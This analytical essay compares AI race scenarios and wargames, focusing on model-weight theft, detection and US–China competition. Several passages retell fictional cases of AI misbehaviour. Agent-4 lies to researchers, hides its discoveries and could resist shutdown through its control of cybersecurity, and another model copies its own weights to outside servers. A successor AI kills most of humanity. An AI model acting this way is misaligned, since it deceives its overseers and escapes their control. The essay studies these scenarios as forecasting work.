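The rest of the race ending depends less and less on how close DeepCent really is. By early 2028 DeepCent's new model is mildly superhuman, while Agent-5 is becoming far better than the best humans in every field. Agent-5 nevertheless persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and DeepCent's model makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries put their AIs in charge of factories and armies. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace and design a joint successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two AIs rather than their governments, and in mid-2030 it kills almost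 everyone.

China's model takes part in that bargain, but the disaster doesn't depend on China having a model. The first model to escape human control is American, and it escapes because OpenBrain kept using Agent-4.

### How the slowdown ending spends the lead

In the slowdown ending, the committee first locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so that the copies can communicate only in plain English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its expertise in alignment (getting AI to have the goals its developers intend) by five. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work and catch them in contradictory lies. Once the researchers have proof that Agent-4 was hiding its discoveries, OpenBrain shuts it down.

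In the comments on the launch of *AI 2027*, one reader asked why Agent-4 didn't fight back, since it could read the company's network traffic and would have seen the decision coming. One of the authors called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at company politics, and that the committee might act before Agent-4 heard of the decision. The author added that trying to escape earlier would also have been very risky. The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too, and that the committee could hardly prepare the lock in secret while Agent-4 was in charge of cybersecurity.

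OpenBrain gave Agent-4 responsibility for its network partly because of the extreme risk of Chinese infiltration. Fear of another theft thus helped put the least trustworthy model where it could best resist being shut down, which makes the slowdown ending harder to believe.

OpenBrain builds its next model, Safer-1, on the original training of Agent-2, the model that China stole. Safer-1 is easier to supervise because it reasons in English, but it speeds up algorithmic research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. OpenBrain has spent October making a worse model than the one it had in September, while DeepCent has continued at full speed.

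In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act to protect what is left of the lead. The government shuts down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Their chief executives cooperate in return for a share in running the combined project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has 70%, but the other 20% is in small clusters, in critical use or otherwise too hard to bring in.

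By December OpenBrain has lost its two-month lead, and DeepCent's models are similar in ability to its own. But OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's computing power, up from twice as much. China fears it will never catch up. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get a slowdown. Diplomats discuss a joint project, an international inspectorate and a complete pause, but neither government wants to be seen to give in or trusts the other to comply, so they adopt none of these.

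OpenBrain recovers slowly. In January 2028 it has Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October. DeepCent suspects its own model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that doesn't work. The narrow gap pressures both projects to take risks, and it does more harm to DeepCent, which has fewer chips.

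In February, OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a research multiplier of 200 and DeepCent's model has one of 150. OpenBrain has five times the computing power, but its multiplier is only a third higher, and American sabotage may account for even that lead. The attacks slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% in February. If the 150 already includes the 40% loss, DeepCent's multiplier would have been 250 without sabotage, higher than OpenBrain's. The scenario doesn't specify whether the 150 includes the loss, although Dean's definition of sabotage suggests that it does.

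OpenBrain uses its pause to build a safer model, but the race soon resumes, and the President decides to try to defeat China outright. In April some researchers ask for more time to check Safer-4, a superintelligent model tested for safety mostly by other AIs, but they are refused because DeepCent is close behind. The ending turns out well largely because Safer-4 is aligned. DeepCent's misaligned model betrays China in a secret bargain with Safer-4, and by 2030 the Chinese government has fallen and the United States in effect controls a world government.

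### The same story without the theft

If China never got Agent-2, but its spies kept sending home algorithmic secrets and DeepCent stayed six months behind, DeepCent would have roughly what OpenBrain had in February by August 2027, a model that triples the pace of research rather than multiplying it by ten. When the committee votes in October, DeepCent would be about where OpenBrain was in April, when it had an early version of Agent-3.

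OpenBrain's pause sets it back about three months, from October until Safer-2 restores its earlier level in January. Without the theft, if DeepCent made the same progress as fast as OpenBrain did, it would still be three months behind when Safer-2 is ready. The theft erases OpenBrain's whole lead by December.

Six months is probably too low an estimate of how far DeepCent is behind OpenBrain. To keep the gap from growing while research accelerates, DeepCent would have to repeat each of OpenBrain's speed-ups six months later with about half the chips. Stolen secrets would help, but probably not enough to make up for having fewer chips.

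A larger gap would also make American sabotage effective sooner. If DeepCent were six months behind in August, its hacking horizon would be between the 5 hours OpenBrain had in December 2026 and the 24 hours it had in April. OpenBrain's horizon of 400 hours would be 17 to 80 times as long. On the workshop participants' estimates, that advantage would be enough to gain an extra month of lead within three months, and OpenBrain would have that advantage in August instead of December. This assumes that the United States would attack DeepCent even if there had been no theft. It probably would, since Dean describes both sides sabotaging each other on a small scale from 2026.

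China would also no longer clearly be the nearest rival. In July 2027 the trailing American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind as well. A pause would let them catch up, but the President can use the law to deal with American companies. The committee would therefore give less weight to the warning that a pause would hand control of the future to China.

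The theft seems to do a lot of harm, but a six-month lead could make the race more dangerous in other ways. In August, American defence officials wonder whether a lead of that size would leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack. If they believed they had one, they would be more tempted to use it, and China's leaders would have more reason to act first. Even with DeepCent only two months behind, Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

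The theft of Agent-2 in February may have prevented a more damaging one, because the government tightens OpenBrain's security partly in response. Without it, China might have had a better chance of stealing Agent-3 or Agent-4 during the summer. A theft of Agent-4 in September would have left DeepCent nearly level with OpenBrain just before the vote, which is worse for the advocates of a pause than a two-month gap.

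On balance, removing the theft improves the slowdown ending more than it changes the race ending. It gives the committee's researchers perhaps three extra months, which they badly want, if the committee votes to slow down. But a vote to keep using Agent-4 still leads to the same misaligned successor on the same date, however far behind DeepCent is. The extra months might also persuade two more members to vote for a pause, but that is a guess about politics, and the same officials' behaviour in November gives little reason to expect it.

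### Whether computing power decides the race anyway

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, thinks chips matter more than espionage. Its *Why America Wins*, a reply to readers who thought the scenario underestimated China, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China about 15%, and expects little change through 2027. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives similar shares of total computing power, 77% and 12%.

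A fivefold national advantage produces only a small lead because American chips are spread over many companies. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI has 5% to 10%. If China puts 10% of the world total into one project and the leading American company has 15% to 20%, the American company has at most twice as much. The estimate assumes that China centralises quickly and almost completely, that American companies barely do, and that the United States continues to enforce its export controls badly. If any of these assumptions is wrong, America's advantage is larger.

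The AI Futures Project also argues that China can't make up the difference with talented people. In its model, a workforce 1,000 times larger, all as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The project concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference. That seems too dismissive. If extra researchers helped at the same diminishing rate throughout, doubling their number would make research about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it about 1.9 times. That could offset much of a twofold disadvantage in chips, although part of the 25-fold gain comes from the quality of the AI researchers rather than their number.

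*Why America Wins* describes China as three to six months behind through 2028 and never able to close the gap fully. AI 2027, the scenario it defends, has DeepCent two months behind in August 2027 and level in December in the slowdown ending. The difference matters because the opponents of a pause rely on the two-month figure.

Computing power may still decide who would win a long race. A stolen model comes without chips, so the victim's lead starts to grow again, as it does in the story from April onwards. But the committee votes only eight months after the theft, when DeepCent is still much closer than it would otherwise have been. The theft therefore affects how much time OpenBrain thinks it has when it makes its most important decision.

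The slowdown ending supports both halves of this. OpenBrain can give up its whole lead and still recover because it can take over its competitors' chips, which DeepCent cannot match. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on scenario co-author Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, likewise outlines a rough American strategy that puts preserving the advantage in computing power first and protecting technical secrets from Chinese espionage second. Someone who accepts this should worry less than the committee does about a pause of a few months.

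Critics have disputed the assumption about China's position from both directions. One reader of the launch post for *AI 2027* pointed out that China had gone from about five years behind to perhaps three months behind in two years. Extending that trend would put China ahead in 2026, and the reader gave this at least even odds. In July 2026, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* described Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, as able to compete with the latest models from leading American laboratories. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation, and does not list stolen weights as a cause.

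If Chinese developers can stay close without stealing weights, a no-theft version of the story should start with a gap smaller than six months, and the theft would change less. But public models are a poor guide to how close they are, because the leads in the story are between the best internal models, which outsiders can't compare. The scenario's notes give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which came out a month after OpenAI's comparable o1, although OpenAI had probably had something similar in-house for months.

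China's position also depends on when the rapid acceleration of AI research comes. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls remain weak, and agrees that China would be in a strong position if the acceleration came only then.

Another reader of the launch post argued that a Chinese government that believed the scenario should blockade Taiwan at once. The reader reasoned that China's shortage of chips leaves the future in American hands in both endings, and that only a blockade would equalise access to chips within a few years, but was unsure whether China could do this without escalation. In the story, China steals a model and postpones a decision on Taiwan, but the theft relieves the pressure for only a few months. By August, China's hawks are calling for action against the island, and in the slowdown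 ending China is considering war by December.

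## Theft in other written scenarios

Other scenarios about the same rivalry between American and Chinese AI developers differ on whether anyone steals weights. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes a theft that follows almost the same course as the one in *AI 2027*. Anthropic and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, each describe a close race in which nobody steals weights.

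### CFG's arms race

CFG's *The future of AI*, an undated set of stories that begin in mid-2025, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI automates its own research and in whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop it. A rival state succeeds in stealing weights in only one of the five, "Arms race".

In that story the leading American developer is an invented company called FrontierAI. In 2026 it shows the National Security Council a model that has, on its own, found unknown flaws in widely used software. The President secretly brings the three leading American developers into a joint project with the government, to be run in new data centres cut off from outside networks. China soon finds out, merges its own AI companies into a consortium and looks for a shortcut. Its Ministry of State Security decides to break into FrontierAI's servers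 but holds off for now, because the Americans would tighten security if they discovered a theft, and China would probably not get another chance.

By early 2027 the isolated data centres are nearly ready, so China has to act. With help from an insider who has worked at FrontierAI for two years, it copies the weights of several recent models. The United States "quickly discovers the breach", but CFG doesn't explain how, or whether "quickly" means hours or weeks.

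American officials decide to keep the theft out of the news. The National Security Agency expands its spying on Chinese AI, and investigators look into the finances and personal ties of everyone who works at the top American developers. Cyber Command starts probing China's networks for weaknesses. A month later, the United States stops European companies from selling China chipmaking tools and spare parts. It gives the European Union no warning, and the President of the European Commission responds with a speech that all but confirms that the secret American project exists.

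By June 2027 China has fully caught up, but it has trouble running the stolen models efficiently on its own hardware. It keeps them out of its military operations in case someone has poisoned their training data, and uses them to speed up the training of its own next models. Within months it is somewhat behind again, because its infrastructure is weaker and it lacks the American engineers' unwritten know-how. The main retaliation comes in February 2028, about a year after the theft, when an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's largest AI site. This sets China back by a month, which seems minor compared with the benefit of access to several of the world's best models.

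The theft therefore gives China perhaps half a year of parity. By mid-2028 its leaders fear that the United States will have superhuman AI before 2029. They propose a pause in military AI and link it to Taiwan, but the Americans refuse because neither side could verify the pause. China then invades Taiwan in one ending and blockades it in the other.

### How far the two thefts agree

In both stories, China expects only one chance to steal a model, waits for a better one, and relies on an insider to steal it in early 2027. The Americans find out quickly and retaliate. China struggles to run the stolen model on its own chips, then falls behind again.

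This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups had spoken and may not have reached the same plot independently. CFG thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, among its outside advisers, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse the result. CFG's account of its methods also discusses *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

The stories differ in what the discovery of the theft changes. In AI 2027, OpenBrain improves its security largely because of the alarm. In "Arms race", the Americans were already moving their most important work to isolated data centres, so their later models would have been better protected even if nobody had noticed the theft. The discovery there matters more for diplomacy, leading to the chip sanctions and the quarrel with Europe.

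The secrecy in CFG's version is also new. If China doesn't know that the Americans know about the theft, its remaining spies may carry on as before, and American counterintelligence can watch them. But the secret probably wouldn't last, because background checks on every employee of the leading developers, followed within weeks by new sanctions, would strongly suggest to China that the Americans knew.

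### A failed theft that exposes a leak

CFG includes a second attempt in "Licensed utopia", one of the endings of its "Diplomacy" scenario. By 2032 the United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries have a treaty under which companies need a licence to develop the most advanced AI. When they allow the release of more capable models, a country outside the treaty tries to steal the weights from computers that a licensed company uses to serve its customers. (Earlier in "Diplomacy" a model copies its own weights to rented servers, which is a different event because no rival takes them.)

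The attack fails, but the investigation reveals that two researchers had given away important algorithmic insights under blackmail. CFG doesn't say how long this had gone on or how much the insights helped the country that got them. The treaty members temporarily stop issuing licences and tighten their security rules. The European Union wants to move the models into highly secure public facilities and let companies use them only through an interface. Other members and the licensed companies object that this would stall innovation.

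As in AI 2027, the victims do not notice at first that secrets have been stolen. They find out because someone also tries to steal the weights, which prompts them to investigate. This is a plausible way for a leak to come to light. A thief who wanted only the secrets might have kept both researchers in place for years.

### Close races without stolen weights

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts two futures, neither of which includes a theft of weights. In one, the US government closes the loopholes in its controls on chip exports and suppresses distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other it does not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese developers stay close by using American chips in overseas data centres and distilling American models, which they also use to speed up their own research.

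Detection hardly matters here because the victims already know about the distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have publicly condemned it, and the White House has published a memo about it. The two futures differ in whether the government acts. Anthropic also expects that a close race, much like the two-month gap in AI 2027, would lead companies to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and make governments hesitate to regulate them.

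Anthropic leaves out a break-in, which is odd because its own weights would be a prime target. It is arguing for policies on chips, distillation and the export of American AI, and a break-in might have distracted from them. But its first future would make theft more tempting. A rival that was 12 to 24 months behind, and had lost its easier ways of keeping up, would gain far more from stolen weights than DeepCent does when it is six months behind. It would also find the weights harder to use. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, so a theft might help the rival catch up only briefly.

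CFG's "Take-off" scenario also has a reckless race without a theft, although another CFG scenario has one with stolen weights. Efficient algorithms put the Chinese developer UnboundAI behind only the top three American companies by mid-2026, and an alliance arranged by China's President then gives it five times as much computing power. FrontierAI's executives dismiss their researchers' suspicion that the company's models are only pretending to behave well. By 2028 American officials have largely given up hope of a decisive advantage.

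ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, starts with a Chinese success. The developer Z.ai builds an imaginary model, GLM 6, that matches Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed the White House. ChinaTalk describes three ways in which China might handle it:

- Z.ai publishes the weights, as it did with earlier models. The US government complains that China distilled American models to make it and forbids its contractors to build with Chinese open models.
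- The Chinese government gives ministries and trusted companies access first, and the public later gets a weakened version.
- The state keeps the full model for itself and uses it to hack other countries.

In the first case, anyone can download the weights, so there is nothing to steal. In the other two, China has weights that a rival might badly want, but nobody tries to steal them. ChinaTalk's subject is what Beijing would do with such a model, so the absence of a theft is not a forecast that the Americans wouldn't attempt one.

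The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) rates five futures on six scales, including capability, security and global cooperation. It describes the world in 2030 more than the events that led there. In the fastest future, the United States controls access to the leading systems, China is close behind, and the resulting arms race pushes safety aside. None of the five summaries mentions a theft. A description of this kind can place China close behind without explaining how it got there.

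### The scenarios compared

The table gives the main answers for AI 2027, the two thefts in CFG's set, and the closest equivalents in the Anthropic and ChinaTalk scenarios. A dash means the question does not arise.

| Scenario | Who takes what | How the victim learns | How soon | What the victim does | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | China steals the weights of Agent-2 | An AI monitor flags the transfer | The same morning | Tightens security and attacks DeepCent's networks | Nearly disappears, then is two months by August 2027 |
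| CFG, "Arms race" | China steals the weights of several FrontierAI models | Not stated | "Quickly" | Keeps quiet, vets staff, restricts chip equipment, later cuts power to China's main site | Gone by June 2027, then slowly returns |
| CFG, "Licensed utopia" | An unnamed state fails to get weights but has obtained secrets | An investigation of the failed attack exposes the leak | Not stated | Suspends new licences and tightens security | Not stated |
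| Anthropic, second future | Chinese developers distil American models | Developers and officials already know | Before the story starts | Too little | A few months, against 12 to 24 in the first future |
| ChinaTalk, first case | No theft of weights; the US alleges distillation | – | – | Bars contractors from building with Chinese open models | China matches Mythos |

Only two of these rows contain a successful theft of weights. In both, the victim finds out fast and knows whom to blame.

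### Why authors let the victim notice

An unnoticed theft leaves an author little to write about the victim's officials, who carry on as before while the rival's models improve. Once the victim finds out, everyone has a reason to act. In "Arms race" the discovery leads to the staff checks, the sanctions, the quarrel with Europe and eventually the attack on China's power supply. Without it, these events would need new causes or have to be cut.

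In both stories, the risk of discovery gives China a reason to delay the theft. A similar risk restrains China in ChinaTalk's scenario, where the state keeps GLM 6 for itself. Beijing knows that the Americans are watching for attacks and doesn't want to inflame relations with them, so it hacks less prepared countries instead.

None of this proves that the writers chose detection for convenience. They also wrote about thefts that go unnoticed for a while, such as those by the spy inside OpenBrain and the blackmailed researchers in "Licensed utopia". But those leaks mostly stay in the background until somebody discovers them, whereas the theft of weights is a turning point, where a writer most needs other characters to react.

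Convenience is a bigger problem for *AI 2027* than for CFG, because *AI 2027* tries to predict the future. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought and to give policymakers varied starting points, so an unexplained discovery does them little harm. *AI 2027* says it was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. This makes it less likely that the theft was shaped to fit a conclusion, but the problem remains, because asking what happens next probably favours events that lead to further events.

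Their best defence is Dean's forecast, which put the chance of discovery within a month slightly above 50%. Authors who can tell only one story may reasonably choose the more likely outcome at each step. But an event with a 55% chance looks the same in a story as one with a 95% chance.

Scenarios can show this kind of uncertainty by branching, but none of these has one branch in which the victim detects the theft and another in which it doesn't. AI 2027 branches at the committee's vote and "Arms race" at China's move against Taiwan, so the victim has noticed the theft in all four endings. ChinaTalk's staff gave odds for their three cases and disagreed, with one giving 65% to staged access and another 45% to state secrecy.

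### A scenario written as a plan

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the group tests policies by telling them as stories because many ambitious plans fail when someone works through the details.

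In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a story cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. According to Friedman, the individual authors give their plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

The same objection applies to weight theft. Anyone who used AI 2027 or "Arms race" to test a response plan would be assuming that the victim discovers the theft. The test would leave out thefts that are never detected, in which case the plan would never be used.

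*AI 2040* would also change what is worth stealing. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo called on companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. Rivals would then have little reason to spy on a developer's methods, but they could still avoid the cost of training by copying the weights.

One reader of the launch post wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of any far more efficient way to build superintelligence, and that each could use it without telling the other, which would make stealing the other's weights unnecessary.

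## Theft as a move by players in Intelligence Rising and similar games

The people who run Intelligence Rising, a wargame about the race to build advanced AI, say players often steal from each other. In the AI Futures Project's game, by contrast, China already has a stolen model when play begins.

### Origin and rules

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as an unnamed role-playing exercise. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, first tried it out with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Avin developed it over the next two years with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early events, with 3 to 70 participants each. In the free-form version, players chose their own roles and could attempt any action,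 and some tried espionage.

These players also had instructions to act realistically without being too cautious, so about one in ten of their actions should be something they thought the real actor had only a 10% chance of doing. This helps a game produce surprising futures. It also means that a player who stole something didn't necessarily expect the real government or company to do the same.

The designers gave the game a fixed structure at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which usually covers two years, a team assigns its researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock which others. It also chooses two "policy actions", which can be almost anything. Because a team gets only two, a government that wants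 to steal a model has to give up another action, such as regulating a product or courting an ally.

Each team has a budget, soft power, hard power and cyber power. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of briefing slides for players, teams use cyber power to hack others or defend themselves. A team can win by safely developing the most advanced AI on the tree, or by getting one of its four resources three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if somebody develops the most advanced AI without enough safety work.

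Since a large lead in cyber power wins the game outright, teams have a reason to build cyber power even if they don't plan to steal anything. Once they have it, theft is an obvious use for it, so some of the theft in the game may result from the scoring.

### How the facilitator resolves a theft

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a typical action in which the players of the Chinese government break into Alphabet's systems, watch its research and copy what they find. The players agree on the action in private and mark it as secret. The slides require at least one of a team's two actions to be public, so under those rules a team can try this once per round. A game has four to six rounds. All teams commit to their actions without seeing anyone else's, so Alphabet can't react to the break-in that turn, but it may have expected one and spent an action on defence, for example by pooling its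 cyber power with the US government's.

The outcome depends on the two sides' cyber power and on dice. According to the slides, a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success, but neither the slides nor the two papers give the number of dice rolled for a theft. If, for example, each side rolled one die per point of cyber power and the thief needed more successes than the defender, a thief with five points would beat a defender with three about 55% of the time. If an ally added three points to the defence, the thief's chance would fall to about 30%, but a thief that tried once in each of three rounds at those odds would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Rules like these would make theft common over a whole game even when the defenders cooperate.

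Because the action is secret, the facilitator decides the outcome privately. China's players presumably hear whether it worked. Neither paper describes a test for whether Alphabet's players notice, or whether a failed attempt exposes the thief. In the early version, facilitators reported results either to individual teams or to everyone in a "world update" at the start of the next turn. They revealed anything still hidden in a debrief after the game, so an unnoticed theft could stay secret until then.

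The designers wrote an optional rule for a similar problem, cheating on AI treaties. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator can secretly ask each one whether it will comply or cheat, and how easy it is to cheat depends on how much effort has gone into verification. An equivalent rule for theft would let a company improve its chance of noticing a break-in by putting effort into detection. Without one, the facilitator has to judge detection from a team's cyber power alone, although a real company can be good at keeping intruders out and bad at spotting those who get in.

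Long turns also obscure how quickly a victim discovers a theft. Discovery on the same morning, as in *AI 2027*, and discovery after four weeks would both fall within a single turn of Intelligence Rising. A victim that learns of a theft in the next world update may have been unaware of it for up to two years of game time.

### The 43 games

The main evidence about what players do comes from the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Four groups came from AI companies, seven from think tanks or other non-profits, and seven from university courses. In at least 39 games, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

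The study is based on facilitators' reflections, not a log of moves. Alexander Saeri, the only one of its four authors who had not facilitated the games, led the other three through a structured exercise. They agreed on three questions: what decision-makers need to hear, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their views. Each facilitator wrote answers alone, and then they sorted the answers into groups together. They had been exchanging lessons from their games for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent.

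The facilitators named theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets as one of the most common things they saw across all the games. Their judgment deserves some weight because between them they had watched every game, but it isn't a count. It doesn't show whether a theft took place in every game or how many attempts failed. After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form rating the presence of 11 themes, including espionage and cyber-operations, which might have allowed a rough count. They did so for only 17 of the 43 games, and the study's results include no totals from the forms.

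The results also don't distinguish between stealing weights and stealing secrets. A team that succeeds at theft in the game gets another team's research, which the facilitators treat as equivalent to model weights. They don't mention whether the thief then has trouble running what it stole, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*.

Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and its designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be so that players would take rapid change seriously. They later found, to their chagrin, that the game's pace had been surprisingly accurate. They also wanted players to appreciate how much cybersecurity matters, so its importance in the games is not very surprising. Nobody ran comparison games without theft, so the facilitators can describe what followed the thefts but can't tell how the same games would have gone without them.

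The players' reactions are still some evidence of what people would do after a theft. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were very bad at predicting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. People who acted out the roles and dealt with each other predicted those decisions much better. This research doesn't support the outcomes that a die or a facilitator decides, such as whether the theft works.

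### Who steals, and who finds out

Early in a game, teams widely use cyber power to steal intellectual property and sabotage research. This is common among companies and more common among governments. Governments also use traditional espionage, and in one of the study's examples the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals at Western AI companies for details of secret research.

Intelligence Rising is less one-sided than *AI 2027* and CFG's "Arms race", where only China succeeds in stealing a model. In another of the study's examples, the US government and Microsoft attack Tencent's secret project to build the most advanced AI.

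Theft matters most towards the end of the game. By then, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, one bloc surprisingly often leads in AI while the other leads in cyber power, so the bloc that is behind in AI is better able to steal. A single successful operation can then erase a lead built over the whole game. Pooling defences reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the result still depends on dice rolls.

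Many of the thefts were secret, and the facilitators recall that unsuspecting players were frequently "blindsided" late in the game, when they learned that their earlier successes might not matter because they had failed to secure their systems. This is the study's clearest evidence that victims can remain unaware of a theft for some time, whereas the theft in *AI 2027* causes immediate alarm.

The players evidently found out in the end, but the study doesn't explain how. They may have detected the break-in, heard about it from the facilitator, or worked it out when a rival suddenly caught up. The study also doesn't report how many thefts were revealed only in the debrief. Facilitators probably remember a dramatic revelation better than an unnoticed theft that changed nothing, so their recollections may make discovery seem more common than it was.

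Identifying the thief is much easier in the game than in reality, where there would be more suspects. The game has only four teams, which usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, so Alphabet's players have only one or two suspects as soon as they know of a theft.

Players may also be more willing to steal near the end of a session. They know roughly when the game will finish, and a team that steals in the last round won't face consequences in later rounds, whereas a real government has to live with the consequences of getting caught.

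### What happens after a late theft

A theft that succeeds on the final turn immediately changes the race and often destabilises it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a range of outcomes but don't say how often each occurs. The two blocs may escalate to cyber or military attacks, or the shock may lead them to negotiate. Sometimes nobody reacts, and both blocs go on to deploy their systems.

If both blocs deploy, more than one team reaches the most advanced AI on the final turn, an ending the facilitators see often. Theft can cause this, but so can a published breakthrough, which in the study's example allows several companies to build the system at once. Each team then rolls separately for whether its system is safe, and the outcome is bad if any system is unsafe. If every system had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome would be 70% with one system, 49% with two and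 34% with three.

A theft that lets a second team deploy adds another roll, and the thief may have worse odds than the developer it stole from. The facilitators warn that teams can be at very different stages of safety research near the end of the game, partly because they lack time to adapt existing safety work to a system it wasn't designed for. A team that has just stolen a rival's technology seems especially likely to have this problem.

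No team in the 43 games chose to delay deployment of the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew a good deal about AI risk and had talked about safety in character. Theft can't be the whole explanation, since the result was the same in every game regardless of what had been stolen. The officials in the race ending of *AI 2027* behave in much the same way.

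The game encourages players to deploy the system, because deploying it safely is one way to win and the session is nearly over. Some groups slowed down earlier, and the facilitators report that pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI often prevented a catastrophe, though they consider such caution perhaps less realistic. They don't report whether anyone had stolen anything before these pauses, so the study can't show whether a theft makes players less willing to pause.

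Deception makes it harder to stop AI development. In most games, teams secretly do what they publicly condemn. For example, Microsoft might sign a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before the safety research is complete, then carry on with the forbidden work. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and those games usually had at least one defector with substantial research resources. Theft would add to the problem, because a treaty that limited only research would not stop a signatory from stealing what another had already built.

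In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks the leader to keep it from deploying. It may know from spying how close the leader is. In the study's example, China and Tencent learn of Alphabet's project and launch a joint cyber-operation to halt it or, if the project succeeds anyway, to be able to steal the result. If Alphabet detected the intruders, it would have trouble telling whether they had come for sabotage or theft.

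Running the game has made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) also reports that the game's developers have grown more concerned about this over time. A few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. In the facilitators' experience, military conflict never improves the ending, because it destroys data centres and safety research and gives the survivors a strong incentive to rush. They have also found that building up cyber power can be more destabilising than building up armed forces, possibly because teams can do it in private.

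The facilitators regard a failure to secure AI systems, and the theft that results, as one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. It is unclear how many of the wars in their games started this way, so this is better read as the opinion of three experienced facilitators than as a measured result. Theft might in principle also make an attack less likely, though they give this less weight. They think the runner-up attacks because it sees the leader's AI as a threat to its existence, and a runner-up with a copy of that AI has less to fear.

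### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project has run its own game more than 30 times. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They take roles such as the US President, China or the chief executive of the leading AI company.

The game starts after China has stolen the superhuman coder, so no player decides whether to steal it. The American players presumably know about the theft, since it is in the game's public description, so the game provides no comparison with people who don't know.

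Much less is on record about thefts during play. The AI Futures Project says its games always include cyberattacks, sometimes include an invasion of Taiwan, and have escalated into a world war a few times. It doesn't distinguish attacks meant to steal a model from those meant to sabotage one, or explain who learns of a successful theft. A reader of *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project's appeal for help with a digital version, asked for a write-up of the exercise because the public summary included so little about its mechanics.

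Two players' accounts show that dice settle some questions in the game. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a dozen people around a table playing 30-minute rounds, each representing a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to set its values, which made it willing to put its own survival above the good of humanity. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an earlier version that he played in November 2024. In that game, one die roll decided who won a power struggle over a merged American AI project, and another made the AI well-intentioned. Neither player mentions a theft. Dice may well decide thefts too, but this is a guess based on their use in the power struggle.

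Another participant wished for more faithful responses to the players' creative strategies, because the game master had time only for quick, improvised rulings. This would matter a lot for detection, since the result of telling the company's security staff to look for intruders would depend on the game master's opinion of such searches and might differ for the next group.

The exercise has shorter rounds than Intelligence Rising, which makes it better suited to studying when a victim discovers a theft. Because each round covers a few months, a facilitator could hide a later theft from its victim for one round and reveal it in the next, while the victim still had time to respond. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a facilitator has done this.

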